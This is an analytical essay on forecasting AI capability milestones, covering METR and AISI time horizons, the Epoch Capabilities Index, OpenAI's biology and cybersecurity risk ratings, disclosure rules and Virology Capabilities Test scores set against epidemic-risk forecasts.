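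The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) computes time horizons for hacking tasks, mostly at 80% reliability, and has reached the same ceiling. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raises growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to nearly 6. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any single earlier model only changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend up to February didn't depend on any one model.

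The highest estimates are weaker. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

AISI can compute a time horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed too often for AISI to fit a curve. GPT-5.5, for instance, solves the sixth long task every time without the cap. A fixed cap makes models comparable over time, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could do with a larger token budget. In AISI's simulated networks, models get up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and their performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A question about AISI's horizon should therefore specify the 2.5-million-token limit. Otherwise, AISI could make the horizon jump, or make it impossible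 to compute, by changing one setting. Forecasters should also treat the answer as a measure of performance on a small token budget.

The wording of a question must also specify which version of a model counts. AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's network simulations. It finished The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Doroshenko's June listing missed the Cooling Tower result.

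The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview also confused a public argument about its hacking ability. Sceptics pointed out that it was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that this was true of the early version, but the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" was also for an early version. A question about "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore have had two defensible answers. Asking about "the best result for any version available to outside users before the deadline" would have avoided this, but it would exclude versions that a developer keeps to itself, which may include the most dangerous one.

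### What happens when the measure changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks of different difficulty, 37 of them at the start of 2026, so that newer tests can still distinguish between AI systems when older ones are saturated. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The index's units are abstract, but they imply scores on particular tests. Cotra estimates that an index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

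Epoch AI's version of the index for hacking is an example of this. The benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, and the gap between the models became clear only when harder benchmarks appeared. The number also depends heavily on judgement. Epoch AI treated 95% as the maximum score on CyberGym, because some of the test's descriptions are too vague, and 65% as the maximum on another test, because not all of its vulnerabilities can be exploited. It couldn't use the Cooling Tower completions because AISI hadn't published the model's average number of steps.

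Because Epoch estimates everything together, new data can change an unchanged model's score. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives it 169. Whatever the reason for the difference, a question about that model's score would have needed to specify a date.

AI Digest has different rules for handling changes to the two measures. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a copy of the survey question, the resolver will switch to an updated task suite if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has the resolver use "the most recent official ECI scores" even if Epoch has changed its method. If the meaning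 of the scores has changed, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Eli Lifland makes the final decision on both questions.

The METR clause better preserves the meaning of the answer, but it doesn't cover the case where METR publishes a new suite that isn't comparable. Falling back on the old suite would mean using measurements that METR itself calls unreliable above 16 hours. The index clause nearly always produces an answer, but it lets the scale drift and leaves the resolver to decide when it has drifted too far. Re-running old models on the new tasks helps in either case. METR did this for 14 models when it enlarged its suite, but some horizons went up and others down, so the results don't give a simple conversion.

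On 20 November 2026 METR published new results under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. If tasks like that enter the calculation, a ten-hour task in the new suite may be considerably harder for a model than one in the old suite, and the "comparable difficulty" condition could fail.

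The formula for the doubling time can also hide a lack of data. It takes every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record-setter's release and fits a line through the logarithms of their horizons. One trader asked whether Manifold would cancel everything if METR's results became ambiguous, or rule out the clearly wrong answers and split the payout among the rest. Another replied that even if METR never published again, the formula would give 3.7 months, based on seven models up to Opus 4.6. The question about 2026 would then resolve cleanly, but mostly using models from 2025.

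### Forecasts and results by early December

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% METR horizon | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 (April–May) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
| Longest 50% METR horizon | Cotra: 24 hours (January), over 100 if measurable (March) | at least 16 hours in May, about a work week in November |
| Highest Epoch Capabilities Index score | Cotra: 169 (January) | 174 in November |

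The first row comes from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) and members of the public, who were asked about the next eight months. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By the time it closed three weeks later, on 11 May, METR had published a result for the early Mythos Preview that passed the public's median forecast and came close to those of the experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges this.

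They were even more cautious about the longer term. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May to eight hours in late October and about 12 hours by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but the panel's medians are accurate only if progress slowed sharply just after the survey.

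Cotra revised her 24-hour forecast after about seven weeks. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. She also doubted whether the concept still made sense at that length. Most month-long projects can be split among several people, so they may be collections of shorter tasks, and a model that can manage 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size.

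The November figure lies between Cotra's two forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the best horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A work week of forty hours would be almost exactly the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, though she had different tasks in mind. A doubling time of 3.6 months would fall in the "3.5-4 months" answer on Manifold. At one point traders gave that answer 17%, almost the same as each of the three nearest answers, so they had little idea whether the figure would be above or below four months.

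For the index, Cotra started from a top score of 154 and a growth rate of 15.5 points a year, and her forecast of 169 essentially continued that trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the same November newsletter, a gain of 20 points with several weeks left. That score is in the 170 to 175 range, which Manifold's traders once considered the most likely answer, but it is only a point below the next range. A revision a third as large as the change in GPT-6 Astra's score could therefore change which answer wins, even without a new model.

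A higher score on these scales doesn't necessarily mean a model can do more real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave these two models and four others tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of the six met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as those Google reports. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, and part from METR's choice of self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. Some attacks on computer systems fit that description well, so the same horizon may overstate a model's usefulness for office work more than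 for hacking.

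## OpenAI's own risk levels as the answer

A benchmark score or a time horizon doesn't establish how much ability is dangerous. Developers have to judge this when they decide which safeguards a model needs. Under a 2023 policy, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk. For each area, AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would report an AI system with a higher "pre-mitigation score" by 31 December 2025. This score is for a research version of the model, without the safety training that teaches the public version to refuse harmful requests.

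| Area | Starting level | Level needed for YES | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | YES |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | YES |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | YES |

These figures are from Epoch AI's analysis. The starting levels differ from those in an update that Binksmith and colleagues published in May 2025, which has cybersecurity at Medium and CBRN at Low. Epoch AI is right, because OpenAI (2024) rated its model o1-preview Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and Medium for CBRN and persuasion, in September 2024. The levels in the May update also conflict with the survey's wording. If cybersecurity had already been at Medium, the question that asked for Medium would have been true on the day it opened. The organisers wrote that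 part of the update after the survey had closed, so the error need not have misled respondents.

Two of the questions resolved almost at once. Eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy, citing the model's better coding and research engineering. OpenAI's first Medium rating for cybersecurity came on 25 February, in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

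### A new policy in April

On 15 April OpenAI replaced the policy with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets thresholds only for High and Critical. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research and split model autonomy into three parts. It dropped persuasion, which it said it would handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

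The survey's Cybench question had a successor clause, but these four questions did not. In May, AI Digest announced that it would have to declare the CBRN and persuasion questions ambiguous. OpenAI, whose reports were supposed to settle the persuasion question, had stopped using the scale. AI Digest did annul that question, so the 40% forecast can't be scored.

OpenAI rated Deep Research Medium in cybersecurity seven weeks before the rewrite removed that level. In July it judged its next major agent to be below High in cybersecurity, and the first general-purpose model to get safeguards for High came in March 2026. If OpenAI had rated Deep Research after the rewrite, the cybersecurity question would probably have resolved NO or been annulled, even with the same models.

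### Did a model reach High in biology?

AI Digest changed its mind about the CBRN question and resolved it YES. OpenAI had first put a model in the High category for biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It said it was taking "a precautionary approach" and lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, the ability that defined High. OpenAI used nearly the same words for GPT-5.

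The change of category is a fairly small obstacle to a YES. OpenAI had already concentrated on biology in its CBRN ratings, because it considered this the catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. Under the old threshold, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat. The new High threshold keeps only the part about novices and limits it to known biological and chemical threats, so a model that meets it should nearly always meet the old one. There may be exceptions, because the new threshold measures a model's help relative to the tools of 2021, and earlier chatbots might already have provided some of that help.

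The word "treat" raises a harder objection, but YES was still a sound answer because the question asked which classification OpenAI would report, and it reported High. A strict resolver could say that OpenAI reported a decision about safeguards, not a model "as having" a High score. But a score under the old policy was also a classification that OpenAI's own staff had agreed on.

OpenAI's precautionary classification is weaker evidence about the models themselves. Epoch AI concludes that respondents were wrong to doubt that AI could give non-experts meaningful help, and that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar", but a precautionary classification can't establish that. Respondents may have judged the models correctly in July but failed to predict how OpenAI would act under uncertainty.

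The survey's accuracy in this area depends largely on how the biology question is read. The median forecast had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.16 on cybersecurity and 0.12 on autonomy. With biology resolved as YES, it scored 0.49 on that question and averaged 0.26 across the three, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. The average would have been 0.12 if biology had resolved as NO and 0.14 if the question had been annulled.

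Forecasters on Metaculus also had to guess how the resolver would read the question. On *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of the biology question, the combined forecast was 40% at one point, from nine people, and 10% at another. Forecasters could have given a low number because they doubted the models' capabilities or because they expected a strict resolver.

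### The choices behind a rating

OpenAI chooses the tests and can change them between reports. For ChatGPT agent, it revised its set of hacking challenges, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. The company re-ran two older models so that readers could compare, which was good practice. But a forecasting question based on OpenAI's hacking scores would have wrongly shown a steep fall in ability.

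OpenAI also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Results depend on the prompts and tools testers use and the number of attempts they allow, and OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on abilities. METR had access to o1-preview for only six days and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because small changes to the supporting software had improved its performance so much.

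Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. A near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of OpenAI's high-school-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43%. When OpenAI released the full o1 that December, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, pointed out that most of the published tests had used other versions.

People then have to decide which risk level the results imply. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The results for ChatGPT agent were mixed, so the group had a lot of discretion. The model did better than any earlier model on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. It was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven biosecurity experts who each spent three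 to five hours with the model thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months, and said that beginners would still need practical skills.

In September 2024, OpenAI said that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because doing so requires hands-on laboratory skills. In April 2025, it found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area. The need for laboratory skills remained in July, but OpenAI now argued that a series of small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold, and that its earlier models had already been close. A forecaster who extrapolated the April scores would have had no particular reason to expect a High rating in July.

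The clearest improvement was on a test by an outside group, SecureBio, which picked ten very hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows that the new model could do some things o3 couldn't, but it is a poor measure of the overall gain.

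Finally, the developer chooses when to publish its ratings. Pro subscribers had been using Deep Research for about three weeks before OpenAI published the system card rating it Medium. A question with a mid-February deadline would have resolved NO even though thousands of people already had access to the model.

### "Has the capability" and "can't rule it out"

Question writers can decide which kind of developer statement counts. The table applies three possible rules to real system cards. Under the first, a question resolves YES only if the developer states that the model has the capability. The second also accepts a decision to treat the model as having it, or to apply the safeguards meant for it. The third accepts any statement about the capability that doesn't rule it out.

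| Developer's statement | States it | Treats it as present | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, biology (April 2025): "do not reach the High threshold" | NO | NO | NO |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025): treated as High without definitive evidence | NO | YES | YES |
| GPT-5.4, cybersecurity (March 2026): safeguards for High capability | disputable | YES | YES |
| Claude Mythos Preview, known biological or chemical weapons (April 2026): "hard to be confident" | NO | YES | YES |
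| Claude Mythos Preview, novel biological or chemical weapons (April 2026): "does not pass this threshold" | NO | NO | NO |

The GPT-5.4 entry is disputable because OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 as the first general-purpose model "to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". This could mean that the model has High capability, or only that it has the safeguards.

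Anthropic's threshold for known weapons resembles OpenAI's threshold for High. Both concern significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic's also requires that those people be able to deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. Nine months after ChatGPT agent, Anthropic still would not say whether its own, much stronger model had crossed this threshold, but it applied strong safeguards anyway.

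The third rule makes YES easy to reach, so a YES is weaker evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, and a NO is stronger evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it. In this invented example, a cautious developer rates 90% of capable models as High, along with 40% of the others because it can't rule the capability out. The forecaster should then be 69% sure of the capability after a High rating and 14% sure after a lower one. Another developer waits for proof, and rates 50% of capable models and 5% of the others as High. For this developer's models, she should be 91% sure after a High rating and 34% sure after a lower one. A High rating can therefore be much stronger evidence from one developer than from another, or from the same developer before it becomes more cautious than after.

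By 2026 the first rule was also becoming harder to apply. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, so its judgements relied increasingly on trends and staff impressions. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. If safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may publish less analysis of the threshold. A strict question could then resolve NO because the developer no longer thinks it worth determining whether the model has crossed it.

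A resolver who applies the threshold's text directly can find that a model meets it when the developer says it does not. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that can "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this by making people more productive. It rejected that reading and said it would probably revise the policy. A question therefore has to state whether the developer's judgement or the resolver's reading of the threshold decides the answer.

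### Models that stay inside the company

People who write questions about disclosures usually assume that a developer publishes a report when it releases a model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, but this doesn't cover models that the company only uses internally.

Mythos Preview was an exception. For the first time, Anthropic published a full system card for a model it had decided not to release generally. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared on 7 April. A question with a deadline of 31 March would have resolved without taking account of Anthropic's strongest model.

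A question about Anthropic's formal thresholds would not have covered the hacking skills that led the company to restrict access, whatever the question's deadline. Anthropic's scaling policy had not required the restriction, and the company's conclusions under that policy covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. A better question about cyberattacks, if based on developer disclosures, would have been whether a developer would withhold or restrict a model because of its capabilities.

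### Incentives and the record

Many respondents to the survey expected OpenAI to play down its models' risks. The two quick Medium ratings are weak evidence against that, because under the old policy OpenAI could still release any model that scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place.

A High rating in biology required more of OpenAI, which had to train the model to refuse more requests and set up systems to flag suspicious ones for expert review. It did so without proof that the model was dangerous. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the model enabled novices. This is the best evidence in the record that OpenAI doesn't simply hide bad news.

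Still, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the declaration in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy. Calling a product dangerous can also advertise how capable it is. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview both as too risky for general release and as a "striking leap" over its previous model. The prospect of praise and publicity would push a developer towards declaring too much, whereas the respondents feared that it would declare too little.

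The most important incentive may be about timing. OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards are ready, so a High rating before then would delay the product. In February 2025 it described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and in July it announced the rating and the safeguards together. OpenAI may have reported the change as soon as it saw it, or it may have waited until a High rating would no longer delay a release. The published record fits both explanations equally well. Either way, a forecaster should consider how soon the safeguards will be ready, as well as how fast the models are improving.

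The persuasion question shows that a developer can also affect the outcome more bluntly, by dropping a risk category. OpenAI may have had good reasons for doing so, since it now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the capability can be measured and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. But once it dropped the category, persuasion could no longer be rated Low, Medium or High.

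### What only the developer can test

Still, some evidence is available only from developers. They can test models months before release and use versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on unpublished questions about biological threats, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It also had specialists check whether an unrestricted version could help design new weapons. Letting outsiders freely run such tests might teach people how to do harm.

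Questions that rely on self-reports are also easy to resolve. A system card has a date and an author, and reading the relevant passage takes minutes. The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy quickly resolved YES without any investigation, and copies of both on Metaculus resolved the same way.

Outside testing makes a self-report more credible, but it usually depends on the developer's cooperation. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two further benchmarks, the model began answering after about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores fell below o3's, apparently because the product had changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave access to several outside groups, including government bodies, and considered their results in its own assessment. The testers could contradict Anthropic if it misrepresented them, but Anthropic still decided what verdict to publish.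 Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's standard for protecting a High model from theft is so vague that nobody outside the company could show that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

### Legal duties to disclose

By late 2026, some of this disclosure is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply such a framework to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it meets both sets of rules, with its Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

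These duties make it less likely that a question fails because a developer has stopped publishing. They do less to settle what a rating means, because each company writes its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

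SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. As Stelling and colleagues note, it is unclear what counts as a violation, and it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise if it promised only to act "as appropriate". The law could also give developers a reason to promise less.

Unreleased models are also still only partly covered. The document OpenAI published in May covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, but the internal part concerns the risk that a model will get around human oversight. An unreleased model would not fall under that part just because it could help someone make a pathogen. A framework filed with the EU's AI Office can't be used to resolve a public question unless someone publishes it.

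Under the new duties, a question writer can name a company's legally required documents as a fallback in case it stops publishing system cards. The question still needs a clause for when the company renames or replaces its risk categories. For the CBRN question, it would have been enough to say that a renamed category counts if its threshold covers helping novices make biological weapons, and that treating a model as High counts as reporting it as High. AI Digest could then have resolved the question in July 2025 without reversing anything it had announced in May.

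## A virology test and the epidemic it was meant to warn of

A High rating in biology means that OpenAI thinks a model may help novices make a weapon, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to die as a result. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to link what models can do to the risk of deaths by asking the same people about test results and epidemics. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

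Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also made thirteen conditional forecasts of this risk, each of which applies only if AI reaches a particular capability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall, but at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

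The survey also asked when AI would reach each capability. Most participants expected the match on the VCT to come after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had achieved it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

### 322 questions about laboratory problems

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test meant to measure knowledge that virologists usually pick up from colleagues. The researchers collected more than 500 questions from 68 experts, who drew on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

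Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The virologists' low average partly reflects the multiple-response format, in which a test-taker has to select every correct answer. If each question had five statements to judge as true or false, and errors were independent, a virologist who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, while a model that judged 85% correctly would get 44%. A fairly modest difference in accuracy on individual statements can therefore double the score.

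| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The scores for o1 and Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the others come from SecureBio. According to SecureBio, the GPT-5.5 version outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The last score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and developers have since released stronger models.

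Scores rose by about 10 points in the six months to April 2025, and by about 10 more in the following fourteen months. Biology models may have improved more slowly, but the test may also have a practical maximum well below 100%. SecureBio found a few test questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and it isn't obvious which is right. A forecasting question asking when a model will reach 90% on the VCT might never resolve because of mistakes in the key.

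A question about the best score would also have to specify the version of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers report results on different versions of the VCT. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the text-only part of a 279-question version, on which experts average 21.1%. A resolver who compared the score in that report with SecureBio's scores on all 322 questions would be comparing results from two different tests.

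### Why the forecasts were years too late

Forecasters had little trend data on this test. Progress looks easy to extrapolate from the table because SecureBio later ran older models on the finished test to get the early scores. SecureBio itself was surprised to find that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, so the survey's participants could hardly have taken this into account.

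The forecasters could have looked at similar tests, though. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1 scored about 87% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which experts scored 60%. On most public biology benchmarks, models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 and clearly above it two years later, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A forecaster who treated the VCT as one more biology benchmark would have expected models to match experts on it well before 2030.

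There was reason to treat the VCT differently from the earlier tests, because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online, while they mostly covered textbook knowledge or published protocols. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than the other two tests that developers most often use. Someone who thought AI lacked practical knowledge would have expected the trend to stop at this kind of test.

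Participants had to guess the best human team's score as well as the AI's. AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists, but the researchers measured the teams' performance only after the survey. "A top team of virologists" suggests people who get most answers right. A forecaster who knew that individual virologists averaged 22% would probably have expected the team to score much lower than that.

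The VCT may also be easier for a language model than its description suggests. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contain the views of many experts. The model does something like polling hundreds of specialists and reporting the most common answer. That could greatly help someone whose experiment has failed, but it requires no hands-on laboratory skill.

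Both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to match the human score far later than it did, probably mainly because they didn't know what that score was. Without it, a model that was already close would have looked years away. The question could have avoided this by giving a score for AI to reach. Inexperience with AI in the laboratory may also have misled the experts. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether they used language models in their research, all of them said no. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters made the same mistake.

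### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The two risk estimates put a limit on how likely a forecaster can consider the match. Let C be the condition that AI matches the team, and let E be the epidemic. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without the match:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

The last term can't be negative, so P(C) × 1.5% can't exceed 0.3%. A single forecaster who gives both figures can therefore put the chance of a match at no more than 20%, and she can put it that high only if she believes there is no risk without a match. If she thinks the risk would still be 0.2%, she has to put the chance of a match at about 8%.

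The limit applies to a match by a certain date, which the study's two summaries describe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the risk in 2028 if the test results "were achieved in the first quarter of 2026". Its blog post, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes someone performing the evaluation in that quarter. A strict resolver could say that o3 matched the team too early to meet the first version. The second only requires AI to match the team when tested in early 2026, which it would have done easily. Under either version, people who expected the match after 2030 should have given a match by early 2026 a low probability, so their answers were consistent.

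If the forecaster then learns that AI has matched the team, and learns nothing else important, she should raise her estimate of the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, because the unlikely condition has come true.

This reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to the medians of a group. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Risk in 2028 | Risk if AI matches the team | Chance of a match |
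|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| C | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 50% |

The medians break the rule because 50% of 1.5% is 0.75%, which is more than the overall risk of 0.3%. This happens because each median can come from a different person. For the same reason, the fivefold increase needn't describe anyone's opinion. A match would multiply A's estimate by 1.7, B's by 1.5 and C's by 15. Finding out how much a typical participant thought the match mattered would require calculating each person's increase and taking the median.

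### What an early match reveals

The match came years earlier than forecasters expected, so the test may be a poor measure of what they were worried about.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the VCT is hard, meaning that only a model with real laboratory expertise could pass it. She gives a match by early 2026 a 5% chance if the test is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, she should be only 36% sure that the test is hard after a match. If she puts the risk of an epidemic at 2% after a match on a hard test and 0.3% after a match on an easy one, her forecast of an epidemic given a match should be 0.9%. But if she imagines the match while still being 90% sure that the test is hard, she will answer 1.8%.

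Some of the survey's answers suggest that participants made the second kind of estimate. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for the VCT. The difference may be noise, but one would expect the influenza estimate to be clearly higher, because that scenario involves people making a virus, while the VCT involves answering questions about laboratory work. Participants may have taken a match on the VCT to mean that AI had reached expert level in practical virology generally.

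Ho and Berg are more cautious about such results. They consider a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous. Written tests don't measure the manual skill that people learn by doing experiments, and an attacker would also need a laboratory and materials. SecureBio says the VCT doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

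The early date can also make the match more worrying. A model that reached this level in 2030 couldn't have contributed to an epidemic in 2028, but a match in 2025 leaves three years for AI to improve and for more people to get access to it. Governments and companies also have less time to prepare. A forecaster who underestimated progress on the VCT might reasonably expect to have underestimated progress on other biological tasks too.

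These two effects work in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which is larger. The original 1.5% therefore can't be used as the new estimate, and forecasters have to be asked again. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median for 2028 was still 0.3% in a later survey with a different panel and a slightly broader definition of the outbreak.

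### How long it takes to be proved wrong

The forecasts about the VCT turned out to be wrong within months. The forecasts about the epidemic could take centuries to test.

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% and another puts it at 0.3%, and an observer initially considers both equally likely to be right. An epidemic is five times as likely if the risk is 1.5%, so a year with one multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by five. A year without one has a probability of 98.5% under the higher figure and 99.7% under the lower, so it multiplies those odds by 0.988.

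It is easier to add evidence up than to multiply it, so statisticians take logarithms. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, the base of the natural logarithm. A year with an epidemic provides ln 5, or 1.61 nats, in favour of 1.5%, while a quiet year provides 0.0121 nats against it. If 1.5% is the true risk, the average per year is

0.015 × 1.61 − 0.985 × 0.0121 = 0.0122 nats.

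This changes the odds by only about 1.2%. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which would take about 245 years to accumulate at 0.0122 nats a year.

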